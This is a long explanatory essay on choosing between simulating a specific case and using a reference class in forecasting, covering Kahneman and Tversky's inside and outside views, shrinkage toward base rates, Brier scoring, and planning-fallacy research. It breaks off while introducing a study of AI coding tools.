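# When to simulate the future and when to rely on a reference class

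## What is the difference between simulating a case and looking up its reference class?

One way to predict how a building project, an illness or next week's weather will turn out is to simulate the particular case, working through step by step how it will unfold, in one's head or on a computer. The other is to find a reference class, a set of similar past cases with known outcomes, and base the prediction on those outcomes. Psychologists have studied the choice between the two since the 1970s, mostly in people's estimates of how long their own projects will take, and designers of machines that plan ahead now face a version of it too.

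In the best-known example, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman persuaded officials in Israel's Ministry of Education in the 1970s that high schools needed a curriculum on judgment and decision making, and he put together a team to write the textbook. Kahneman recalled in *Daniel Kahneman: Beware the ‘inside view’* that after about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed outline, had written a couple of chapters and had taught a few trial lessons. He then asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to submit a finished draft to the ministry. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

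One member of the team, Seymour Fox, was an expert in curriculum development. Kahneman asked him to recall how other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch had fared from the same stage onwards. Fox said that about 40 per cent of them had never finished. Of those that did, he could think of none that took less than seven years or more than ten. He thought the present team was slightly below average. The team carried on regardless and finished the textbook eight years later, after Kahneman had left the project and the country, but nobody ever used it.

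Kahneman writes that the accuracy of Fox's figures was "surely a fluke" and that a single project cannot validate a method. The more telling detail is that Fox had written down an estimate well within the team's two-year consensus minutes before he recalled a record that pointed to at least seven years. He had the information for both predictions all along but had not connected them until Kahneman asked his question.

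### Inside view and outside view

Kahneman and his long-time collaborator Amos Tversky gave the first careful description of this split in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Defense Department's research agency that was published as a paper in 1979. They divided what a forecaster knows into two kinds. Singular information, or case data, is evidence about the case at hand, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information, or base-rate data, is knowledge of how outcomes have varied across similar cases, such as how well novels sell. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in the reference class, like the 40 per cent of Fox's teams that gave up.

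In 1977 Kahneman and Tversky described an "internal" and an "external" approach to prediction, now usually called the inside view and the outside view. Taking the inside view means predicting from the details of the case itself, while taking the outside view means predicting from the outcomes of a reference class and leaving those details aside at first. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that the inside view produces overly optimistic forecasts because it ties predictions to plans and scenarios.

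Kahneman treats the result from the reference class as a baseline, the prediction one would make knowing only the category, and then adjusts it for the details of the case. For example, someone guessing the height of a woman from New York should start with the average height of women there, and guess higher after learning that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team.

Dan Lovallo, a professor of business strategy, has since regretted the label "outside view." In McKinsey's podcast *How to take the 'outside view'*, he said that listeners take "outside" to mean an outside party, when he and Kahneman meant statistical data. Fox gave the outside view as an insider. A consultant from another firm who builds a detailed schedule of the project is taking the inside view. *Inside vs. outside view*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people also use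 the terms for other contrasts.

### The 1979 corrective procedure

Kahneman and Tversky thought an expert's intuition about a case held useful information but erred in a predictable direction, so they proposed a five-step procedure in which an analyst helps the expert correct it. Their running example is a publisher who wants to know how many copies a book will sell.

1. **Choose a reference class.** It should resemble the case, and its outcomes should be known or easy to estimate. The publisher could use the author's earlier books, books on the same topic, or hard-cover novels in general. A broad class gives better statistics and a looser comparison. The author's own books make the closest comparison, but the new one could easily sell outside the range of those few. Where cases look too different to compare at all, it can help to change the quantity: development costs in two technologies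 may have little in common, while the percentages by which such projects overran their budgets may be quite comparable.
2. **Estimate the distribution of outcomes in the class**, meaning its average and its spread. How many copies does a book of this kind sell? What proportion sell more than 15,000?
3. **Ask for the expert's intuitive estimate**, made from what is particular about this book.
4. **Assess how predictable such outcomes are.** The measure is ρ, the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is 0 when predictions carry no information and 1 when they are perfect. Past records can supply it. Without records, the analyst can ask how often the expert would correctly pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts. If that proportion is *p*, then 2*p* − 1 serves as a rough stand-in for ρ.
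5. **Move the intuitive estimate towards the class average:** corrected estimate = average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − average).

Suppose the expert predicts sales of 12,000, books in the category average 4,000, and the expert would correctly rank 80 per cent of pairs of books by sales. Then ρ is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. With ρ at 0 the formula returns 4,000 whatever the expert predicts, and with ρ at 1 it returns the expert's 12,000.

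Intuitive predictions need this correction because, according to Kahneman and Tversky, people seem to match the rank of their prediction to the rank of their impression. An editor who finds a manuscript more impressive than 95 per cent of those she has read will predict sales in the top 5 per cent. That would be sound if impressions predicted sales perfectly, which no editor believes.

The formula is easy to get backwards. *The outside view*, an online textbook chapter, reproduces a version of the five steps that Lovallo and Kahneman wrote for business readers in 2003. In their example, the intuitive forecast for a film is $95 million, the class average is $40 million and the correlation is 0.6. They compute 95 + 0.6 × (40 − 95) = $62 million, which moves the forecast 60 per cent of the way to the average. The original rule keeps 60 per cent of the gap instead, giving 40 + 0.6 × (95 − 40)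 = $73 million. The original rule is right, because under the later version a perfect forecaster, with a correlation of 1, would have to replace a correct prediction with the class average of $40 million.

Predictability also determines how wide the range around the estimate should be. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for a single case is the range for the class multiplied by √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. With a correlation of 0.4, the range is still 92 per cent as wide as the class's, which many of Kahneman and Tversky's students found hard to believe. With a correlation of 0.6, it is 80 per cent as wide. Even a publisher with good judgment is therefore almost as unsure about one book as about books in general.

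Kahneman and Tversky conceded that such a procedure will almost never predict a runaway success, which an expert may well object to. They replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly marking many ordinary ones as exceptional. This seems right for the forecast itself, and a publisher who would lose more by missing a hit than by printing too many copies can print more without inflating the estimate. They also acknowledged that nobody had yet systematically evaluated the procedure, and offered it as a suggestion for better practice.

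### Three kinds of lookup

Fox looked up how many similar teams had finished, and when. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2012) gives a more everyday example from Kahneman. Students who want to know how long a thesis will take should ask 10 to 15 people from last year's class in the same programme and average their answers.

Two other simple prediction methods use past data from the case itself rather than from a reference class. A no-change forecast predicts that a quantity will stay as it is now, and trend extrapolation predicts that it will keep changing at its past rate.

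The three methods can give different forecasts for the same case. Suppose a town library had 100,000 visits four years ago, then 110,000, then 120,000, and 130,000 last year. The no-change forecast for this year is 130,000, and the trend gives 140,000. Suppose also that 20 similar libraries had grown for three years running, and that their visits fell by 4 per cent on average in the following year. A frequency-based lookup then gives about 125,000. If the question is whether visits will pass 135,000, the no-change forecast gives no and the trend gives yes. If 5 of the 20 libraries grew by the percentage needed to pass that figure, the reference class gives a probability of 25 per cent.

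Whether extrapolating a trend counts as an outside view is unsettled. In a 2002 review, which Hanson copied to a mailing list in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers classed it as an inside view, along with constructing scenarios. Kahneman's own story gives them some support. His team knew how many chapters it planned to write and how long the first two had taken, so its two-year estimate was in good part an extrapolation from its own pace. The estimate failed because the early chapters were easier than the rest and the team's commitment was probably at its peak then. But a trend line doesn't describe how anything will happen, and in that respect it is more like a frequency than a scenario.

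The lookups also fail in different ways. Flyvbjerg, who studies large infrastructure projects, accepts that a forecast from past cases may miss an outcome more extreme than any precedent. Trend extrapolation can predict values beyond any precedent, including impossible ones. The library's 140,000 visits would already be a record, and the same trend, continued for long enough, would predict more visits than the building could hold.

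### What a person simulates, and what a machine does

For a person with a deadline, simulation mostly means imagining the plan being carried out. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found that people predicting when they will finish a task focus more on scenarios built from their plans than on relevant past experience. An author pictures chapter three in March, chapter four in May and a finished draft by autumn. Kahneman's team could picture its plan this way, but it could not foresee the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic crises that occurred over the eight years the project took.

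Machines can simulate much more literally. Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of it. Some agents include a world model, a learned or built model that predicts the next state of the environment from its current state and an action. Given "at shelf 12, facing north" and "move forward", a warehouse robot's world model might predict "at shelf 13, facing north". The agent can feed that prediction back into the model with another action, and keep going to produce a rollout, which is a simulated sequence of steps. It can run several rollouts, add up the predicted reward in each, and take the first action of the one with the highest total. Because each later step starts from a predicted state, an early mistake carries through to the end.

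The closest thing such an agent has to a lookup is its value function, a learned estimate of the total future reward to expect from a given state. It gives a single number without predicting the steps that would lead to that reward. The agent bases that number on its experience of many states, much as Fox based his estimate of seven to ten years on other teams' histories.

An agent built on a language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text how to continue a passage, can simulate a case in writing. Before the agent clicks a button on a web page or runs some code, the model can describe what each available action would do. When booking a seat, for example, it might write that one button will open the payment page and hold the seat for ten minutes, and that another will clear the booking. The agent then chooses between the described results. To use a reference class instead,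 it would look up how often the same click led to a ticket in past bookings.

### Scoring a forecast against a baseline

When the forecast is a quantity, simulation and lookup can be scored by the size of their errors. If the library turns out to have had 128,000 visits, the no-change forecast missed by 2,000, the reference class by about 3,000 and the trend by 12,000. A detailed simulation of the library's year, including its opening hours, staffing and school holidays, would have had to come within 2,000 to justify the extra work. A fair comparison needs many libraries, because one proves little.

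Probability forecasts are harder to score, because a single outcome cannot show that a forecast of 25 per cent was right or wrong. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives an 80 per cent chance of rain on Monday, when it rains, and 30 per cent on Tuesday, when it stays dry, scores 0.065, the average of 0.04 and 0.09.

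Squared gaps: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09
Brier score: (0.04 + 0.09) ÷ 2 = 0.065

A perfect forecaster has a Brier score of 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Scores in between mean little unless one knows how hard the questions were. In a town where it rains one day in ten, someone who always forecasts a 10 per cent chance of rain scores 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. A meteorologist who also scores 0.09 there has added nothing to the base rate. In a town where it rains on half of all days, the base rate alone scores 0.25, so 0.09 would be excellent.

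Forecasters therefore often report a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the baseline's. In the dry town the meteorologist's skill is 1 − 0.09/0.09 = 0, and in the wet town it is 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64.

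## Why can a detailed simulation do worse than a plain average?

Skill can also be negative. In the dry town, where the base rate alone scores 0.09, a meteorologist who scores 0.12 has a skill of 1 − 0.12/0.09 = −0.33 and would have done better to forecast a 10 per cent chance of rain every day. This can happen even though the meteorologist knows the base rate and has the day's weather charts, because a forecast built from the details of a case brings in new errors along with new information, and the errors can worsen the forecast more than the information improves it.

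### Bias, noise and the spread of the class

Suppose a town wants to know how long its new school will take to build, and that similar schools took 20 months on average. The outcome then has two parts:

outcome = class average + case-specific part

The case-specific part is the number of months by which this school will differ from the average because of its site, its builder or a wet winter. It averages zero over the whole class. Suppose its standard deviation, which measures how far outcomes typically lie from their average, is 4 months, so its variance, the standard deviation squared, is 16. A prediction of 20 months for every school misses each one by its case-specific part, so its average squared error is 16.

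A planner who simulates the construction, from the foundations to the final inspection, is trying to estimate the case-specific part and will get it partly wrong:

simulation = class average + case-specific part + bias + noise

Bias is the error the planner makes every time, such as a habit of optimism. Noise differs from one prediction to the next and averages zero: the planner is too gloomy about one roofer and too hopeful about another. Subtracting the outcome from the simulation leaves only the bias and the noise. The simulation therefore beats the class average only if

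bias² + noise variance < variance of the case-specific part

Adding a detail such as the plumber's holiday dates improves a simulation only if it reduces the simulation's bias or noise.

Suppose the planner's noise has a standard deviation of 6 months and the simulations come out 5 months too short on average. Their mean squared error is 5² + 6² = 61, nearly four times that of the plain average. If the planner notices the optimism and adds 5 months to every prediction, the error falls to 36, which is still more than twice that of the plain average.

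A more precise planner, with noise of only 2 months, would have a squared error of 4 after removing the bias, making it much more accurate than the average. With the 5 months of optimism left in, the squared error is 5² + 2² = 29, and the average is again more accurate.

| Prediction | Squared error, noise of 6 months | Squared error, noise of 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| Class average | 16 | 16 |
| Simulation, bias left in | 61 | 29 |
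| Simulation, bias removed | 36 | 4 |
| Best blend of average and unbiased simulation | 11.1 | 3.2 |

These figures assume that the town knows the class average exactly. An average of only ten past schools would be slightly off, adding a tenth of the variance to the squared error and bringing it to 17.6, which is still hard for the first planner to beat.

### How much weight a simulation deserves

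The last row of the table comes from using both predictions. Once the bias is gone, the planner can shrink the simulation towards the class average, keeping a fraction *w* of the gap between them:

blend = class average + *w* × (simulation − class average)

The blend picks up a fraction *w* of the noise and misses the remaining 1 − *w* of the case-specific part. If the noise has nothing to do with the case-specific part, the two errors add up as squares:

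squared error = *w*² × noise variance + (1 − *w*)² × case-specific variance

Raising *w* increases the first term and reduces the second. The total is smallest where the two changes cancel out, which happens when *w* × noise variance = (1 − *w*) × case-specific variance. Solving for *w* gives the shrinkage weight:

*w* = case-specific variance ÷ (case-specific variance + noise variance)

For the first planner, the simulation's weight *w* is 16 ÷ (16 + 36) = 0.31, and the blend's squared error is 0.31² × 36 + 0.69² × 16 = 11.1. That is lower than the average's error of 16, even though the simulation's own error is 36. If this simulation predicts 30 months, the blend predicts 20 + 0.31 × 10 = 23.1 months. The second planner's simulation gets a weight of 16 ÷ 20 = 0.8, so the same 30-month prediction gives a blend of 28 months.

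The weight of 0.8 is appropriate only if the simulation is unbiased. The 5 months of optimism add 0.8² × 25 = 16 to the squared error, for a total of 19.2, which is worse than ignoring the simulation. A planner who knows roughly how large the bias is, but not its direction, can add the square of the bias to the noise variance in the formula. The weight then drops to 16 ÷ 45 = 0.36 and the squared error to 10.3.

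Kahneman and Tversky's corrective procedure used the correlation ρ as the weight, which is 0.55 in the first planner's case, not 0.31. The two rules agree after adjusting for spread. Theirs works for an expert whose predictions vary as much as the outcomes do, like the editor who matches a top-5-per-cent impression to top-5-per-cent sales. The planner's simulations vary more than the schools' outcomes, with a standard deviation of 7.2 months against 4, so ρ has to be multiplied by the ratio of the two, which gives 0.55 × 4 ÷ 7.2 = 0.31.

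### Regression to the mean

Some of the schools that the first planner's simulation puts at 30 months really are slow to build, while others are ordinary schools that got a high estimate because of noise. Together they will take about 23 months on average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When two measures are imperfectly correlated, cases that are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other.

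Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, stated that the less accurate forecasters are, the less their predictions should vary from case to case. People don't follow this rule. In one of the paper's experiments, three groups of students predicted the grade averages of ten hypothetical students from the same ten percentile scores. The first group was told that the scores were the students' grades on another scale. The second was told that they came from a test of mental concentration, on which the same person could score quite differently depending on mood and sleep. The third was told that they came from a test of sense of humour, which predicted grades only loosely.

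Predictions from both tests should have been closer to the average. Yet the second group's predictions varied almost as much as the first group's, with a standard deviation of 0.87 grade points compared with 0.91. Only the sense-of-humour group's predictions varied noticeably less, at 0.69, but that was still too much. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people barely move a prediction toward the average when the evidence resembles the thing they are predicting. A month-by-month simulation of a building project closely resembles a real one, so people probably take it at face value.

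Experienced forecasters also made predictions that were too extreme. The officers on an Israeli army selection board knew from research that their forecasts of candidates' grades in officer school had a correlation of only about 0.2 to 0.4 with the actual grades. With a correlation of 0.3, the forecasts should have varied less than a third as much as the grades. In over 200 cases, the forecasts varied just as much as the grades, except that the officers predicted too few failures.

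People who overlook regression also invent causes for it. Instructors at a flight school noticed that trainees usually flew worse after being praised for an excellent manoeuvre, and concluded that praise does harm. An exceptionally good manoeuvre is partly luck, so the next one will usually be worse whatever the instructor says. When Kahneman and Tversky asked graduate students in psychology to explain the pattern, none suggested regression.

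### Chains of likely steps

When people simulate a plan, they picture the most likely outcome at each step, which can account for much of a planner's optimism. A plan made entirely of likely steps can be unlikely as a whole. Suppose the school has ten construction stages, and each has a 90 per cent chance of finishing on time regardless of the others. The chance that all ten finish on time is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

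A plan with ten independent stages, each 90 per cent likely to succeed, has only about a 35 per cent chance of succeeding overall. *The Simulation Heuristic* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1981) suggests, from informal observation, that a scenario's plausibility depends much more on its weakest link than on how many links it has. If so, the plan will feel about 90 per cent safe. Risks too small to worry about individually also add up. A project exposed to a hundred independent mishaps, each with a 1 per cent chance, has only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding them all.

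Real stages are rarely independent, and correlation can change the 35 per cent a lot. If one permit governs all ten stages, so that they are on time or late together, the whole plan has a 90 per cent chance of being on time. A weaker correlation raises the chance less. Suppose one builder does all ten stages, and 80 per cent of builders are reliable and finish each stage on time 98 per cent of the time, while the rest do so 58 per cent of the time. Each stage still has a 90 per cent chance of being on time, and the plan has a 65 per cent chance. Correlation can also lower the plan's chance. If a shortage of workers always delays exactly one of the ten stages, and each is equally likely to be the late one, the plan is never on time, even though each stage still has a 90 per cent chance.

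If a late stage adds three months and the builder never catches up, ten stages that each have a 10 per cent chance of delay add three months on average, whether or not the delays tend to happen together. A planner who pictures no delays will therefore be three months too optimistic on average, which is a bias in the sense of the formula above. Spare time in the schedule would absorb some of the delay. Psychologists have found the same optimism in people's predictions about their own tasks. In a machine's rollout, early mistakes also compound from step to step.

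### Why detail convinces

Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people often judge how likely an outcome is by how easily they can simulate it, a shortcut they called the simulation heuristic. For example, someone who wonders whether two friends will get on imagines their first meeting. If the imagined events lead to the outcome without a surprise, it seems likely. If getting there takes rare events and strange coincidences, it seems improbable. The shortcut therefore tends to favour success, which usually has one good story behind it, over failure, which can usually come about in many unlikely ways. They offered this as a hypothesis in 1981 and said that research was lacking.

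A conjunction, a claim that two things are both true, can never be more probable than either of them alone, because whenever both are true, each one is true. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda to 142 undergraduates as 31, single, outspoken, and a philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination. They asked which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second option adds a detail to the first, yet 85 per cent chose it. This error is called the conjunction fallacy.

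Expertise gave little protection. When 103 internists ranked symptoms by how likely patients were to have them, an average of 91 per cent put an unusual symptom paired with a typical one above the unusual symptom alone.

The experiment closest to forecasting took place at a congress of forecasters in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events. The second estimate was more than three times as high, although two events together cannot be more probable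 than one of them alone.

People seem to overrate detailed scenarios largely because the parts are causally linked. In another problem, 58 per cent of students thought a randomly chosen man, Mr F., was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the question paired Mr F.'s heart attack with the age of an unrelated Mr G., the share fell to 29 per cent. Each fact was as probable as before, but the age no longer helped explain the heart attack.

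Some psychologists object that a person who sees both statements about Linda may reasonably take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out by rewording the simpler statement to say that Linda was a bank teller whether or not she was active in the movement, and 57 per cent still rated the conjunction higher. The forecasters' experiment is better evidence against this objection because each participant saw only one version. The forum post *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that nobody could therefore have read the shorter version as "suspension but no invasion".

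The forecasters' two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was further off. Thinking of Poland may have reminded people of a real route to a break in relations that the other group had overlooked, in which case 0.14 per cent was too low. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and for showing that an outcome is feasible, but warned against using them as the main tool for judging probability.

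The error is also easier to reduce than the 85 per cent rate on the Linda problem suggests. The rate fell to 56 per cent when students chose which statement to bet on, and to 36 per cent among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and rated each statement on a scale. The error becomes much rarer when the question is about numbers of people instead of probabilities. Asking how many men in a group of 100 have had a heart attack is close to asking about a reference class.

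Coherence can also make people too confident in a simulation. For a 1973 paper, Kahneman and Tversky had students predict grades from two pairs of aptitude tests and told them that every test predicted grades equally well. The scores were highly correlated in one pair and uncorrelated in the other. The uncorrelated pair allows better predictions because its second test adds new information, but the students were more confident when using the correlated pair. The details of a simulation tend to agree because one person made them up to fit together, so their agreement isn't evidence that they are true.

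### What imagining an outcome does to its probability

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. Researchers already knew that people who explain why a hypothetical event might happen then think it more probable, possibly because explaining creates causal links. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) tested whether making the event easier to picture would have the same effect. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning, although the exercise gave neither group new information about the election.

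The psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed such experiments in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He argued that people who explain or imagine a possibility temporarily assume it is true and check how well it accounts for the evidence. A student who assumes that Carter has won will look for reasons why, remember the states where Carter was popular, and read a mixed poll as good news for him, while giving little thought to how Ford might win. On this account, any task that makes people temporarily treat a possibility as true will raise their confidence in it, and repeating the task can raise it further.

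Later researchers treat the finding as well established. Hirt and Markman (1995) called the results consistent, and Tešić and Hahn did the same much more recently when writing about explanations in general. Both statements summarize earlier studies and add no new tests, and they establish only that confidence rises. Whether accuracy falls depends on how good the original estimate was, which few of these experiments could check.

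Scenario consultants advise clients to cure overconfidence by imagining a wide range of futures in detail. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes having political experts do this for the possible break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's account on Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for the different outcomes added up to about 100 per cent before the exercise, but those for Canada added up to 158 per cent on average afterwards. The experts had also raised their probabilities for events that then failed to happen, so their accuracy fell.

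The exercise most misled specialists in the topic who were also "foxes", Tetlock's name for people who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory. Foxes generally forecast better in his research, but here they apparently took each new story seriously, while the theory-driven "hedgehogs" dismissed most of them. Dividing every probability by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100 per cent and turn a 30 per cent chance of Quebec leaving into 19 per cent, but the outcomes with the most vivid stories would still be rated too likely compared with the others.

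A larger experiment had more favorable results for scenarios. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to about 45 minutes of scenario or probability training, or to no training, then scored their forecasts of world events over several months. Scenario training taught people to generate more possible futures and use decision trees. Probability training taught them to consider reference classes, average several estimates and avoid common errors such as neglecting base rates.

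Both kinds of training improved accuracy, and probability training improved it more. The team used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better and always answering 50 per cent on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. In the first week of a question, people working alone averaged 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. In the middle weeks, they averaged 0.40, 0.40 and 0.36. The probability training also taught other lessons, so its lead can't be credited to reference classes alone.

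The two results conflict less than they seem to. The 2014 scenario module included warnings against predicting too much change and against giving probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent, the mistake Tetlock's experts had made. Imagining more futures may well help people who also check that their probabilities add up to 100 per cent.

### Does a base rate throw useful information away?

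A forecaster who weighs the details of a case correctly cannot improve a forecast by ignoring them. The blend in the table beats the class average even for the first planner, whose simulations are very noisy. But someone who simply believes a simulation gives it a weight of 1, which is right only if the simulation has no error.

The shrinkage weight *w* is also exactly the fraction by which blending reduces the squared error of the class average. The first planner's weight of 0.31 reduces it by 31 per cent, from 16 to 11.1, and the second planner's weight of 0.8 reduces it by 80 per cent, to 3.2. With noise of 20 months, the weight would be 0.04 and the reduction 4 per cent, so the town could skip a simulation that took weeks to prepare and lose almost no accuracy.

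People tend to drop the base rate as soon as they have any detail at all. Kahneman and Tversky told some volunteers that a set of 100 personal descriptions covered 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others the reverse. With no description to go on, people correctly gave a 70 or 30 per cent chance that a man picked at random was an engineer. They then read about Dick, a married man of 30 with high ability and no children, in a description written to reveal nothing about his profession. The median estimate became 50 per cent in both groups, although such a description should have left their estimates at the base rate.

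Warning people that their information was poor did not help either. In another experiment, Kahneman and Tversky told one group that students like them correctly guessed a person's field of study from a personality sketch about 55 per cent of the time, and told another group 27 per cent. The second group was less confident, but its rankings of the likely fields were no closer to the base rates.

To choose a sound weight, the town needs a record of earlier simulations and how the cases turned out. Without one, it can't tell its first planner from its second, because both produce equally detailed schedules. Guessing too high is worse than guessing too low. If the town gives the noisy planner the 0.8 that the precise one deserves, the squared error is 23.7, compared with 16 for the plain average. If it gives the precise planner only 0.31, the error is 8.0, half that of the plain average. In general,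 any weight up to twice the best one improves on the class average, and any larger weight does worse.

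## Why do people's plans run late, and does a reference class correct them?

The planning fallacy is the tendency to predict that one's own task will finish sooner than similar past tasks did, even when one knows about them. It appears in most studies that compare students' predictions about their essays, theses and chores with what happened. Students surveyed by Buehler and colleagues remembered finishing about two thirds of their earlier projects later than expected. Yet other students, predicting when they would finish a new task, were on average 70 to 84 per cent sure of meeting the date. Fewer than half met it.

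### Predicted and actual finishing dates

In the first of their five studies, Buehler and colleagues telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were close to finishing an honours thesis. Each student estimated as accurately as possible when they would submit it, then gave two more dates, one assuming everything went as well as it possibly could and one assuming everything went as poorly as it could. The course coordinator noted when each thesis arrived.

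| Students' prediction | Average days from the phone call | Finished by their date |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 11% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 30% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 49% |
| Actual submission | 55.5 | |

Half the students missed even the dates that allowed for everything going badly. The averages cover only the 33 students who submitted. Four others still had not submitted two semesters later, so the average delay for the whole group was longer.

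The estimates were still informative, since the students who expected to take longest usually did (the correlation with actual times was 0.77). Nearly all the misses were underestimates. The worst-case dates removed most of this bias but were no more accurate, missing by 23.2 days on average compared with 22.6 for the best estimates. Many of the best estimates were off by only five or ten days, while a few students finished very late. Moving every date back turned the near misses into overestimates and was still not enough for the very late theses.

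The students might have given early dates to impress the researchers. To check, Buehler and colleagues asked 104 other students about tasks they meant to finish within a week, and told some of them that the study would test their accuracy. Those students were just as optimistic as the rest. On average, schoolwork took 10.7 days instead of the 5.8 the students expected, and personal jobs such as fixing a bicycle took 9.2 days instead of 5.0.

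### What happened when students used their past

In a third study, students thought aloud as they predicted when they would finish a school project. About 71 per cent of their thoughts concerned plans for the work, 3 per cent concerned problems that might come up, and 1 per cent concerned past problems.

Buehler and colleagues then tried to make people consider their past experience. They gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour and was due in either one or two weeks. One group only predicted when they would finish. A recall group first described how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments, and were told to keep this in mind. A linking group did the same, then worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they kept to their usual pattern, and wrote a plausible story, based on past experience, in which that happened.

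| | No prompt | Recall | Recall and linking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual days | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Finished by their date | 29% | 38% | 60% |
| Average miss, in days | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Recalling the past had almost no effect on students' predictions. Linking the past to the task removed the optimism, but the average error stayed the same because some students now predicted too late a date. Students in the linking group both looked up their own record and imagined a gloomier future. No group did only the imagining, so this better simulation of the future may have produced the whole effect.

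Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning, recommends a strict outside view, which would have done badly here. The students said they typically finished 1.3 days before a deadline. Deadlines averaged ten and a half days, so that record predicts about nine days, but the students took fewer than seven. Buehler and colleagues could not explain the difference. Perhaps an hour's tutorial is easier to fit in than the assignments the students had in mind, which would make those assignments the wrong reference class.

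Outsiders were less optimistic and no more accurate. In the last study, other students saw the plans, the past finishing times, or both, of students who were given no prompt, and predicted when those students would finish the tutorial. The outsiders predicted 8.5 days on average, while those students had predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. The outsiders' predictions were off by 2.7 days on average and the students' own by 1.8, a difference small enough to be chance.

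### Competing explanations

According to Buehler and colleagues, people focus on their plans and also explain away earlier plans that went wrong. Their students blamed passing, one-off causes more often for their own late work than for a friend's. Someone who blames last month's delay on a broken laptop sees no reason to allow extra time now that the laptop works.

Motives may also make people's predictions too optimistic. In a 1997 paper, Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald reported that taxpayers who expected a refund predicted much earlier filing dates than other people did, but filed only slightly earlier. Brunnermeier (2008), in *The Planning Fallacy*, separated the problem into biased beliefs and leaving most of the work to the end. He and his co-authors built an economic model in which people enjoy expecting an easy task, and this pleasure outweighs the harm of planning badly. If the model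 is right, rewarding accurate predictions should reduce the optimism and rewarding speed should increase it.

The effort part of the explanation fits Buehler and colleagues' second study. On average, students with a deadline for their schoolwork had 12.9 days to finish it, predicted they would take 5.9 and took 11.0. Their finishing times correlated strongly with the deadlines (0.82), but their predictions correlated only weakly with them (0.23).

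Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie (2005), in *Underestimating the Duration of Future Events*, argued that people do consult the past but remember it as shorter than it was. Someone who spent five hours on a report but remembers four will predict four for a similar report. A written log would correct this error, but thinking harder about one's memories would not. The tutorial students don't fit this account, because their memories pointed to later dates than their predictions did. But the two research groups mostly measured different things, durations and finishing dates. A finishing date also depends on when one starts and what else happens that week, so both explanations may be right for different predictions.

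Plans run late partly because people forget to count some of the steps. Kruger and Evans (2004), in *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate*, had people list the parts of a job, such as holiday shopping or formatting a document, before estimating how long it would take. This made their estimates longer, especially for complicated jobs. Listing the parts is a way to simulate the job more thoroughly. It should help when people forget steps they could have listed, but it won't help much with delays from illness or a supplier's bankruptcy.

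In *From Origami to Software Development* (2012), a review of research on predictions of working time, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen concluded that people tend to overestimate small tasks and underestimate large ones. One reason may be that people who are unsure guess towards the middle, so they might predict five minutes for a two-minute task and one month for a two-month task. Underestimates are still common for the sort of work people plan. *Backward planning*, a paper on whether working back from the finishing date improves predictions, lists studies that found them in personal, academic and work-related tasks.

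### Software developers and their AI tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared people's forecasts, measured times and memories for the same work. In this trial, run for the AI evaluation group METR, sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI tools, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it. When they could, they mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time.

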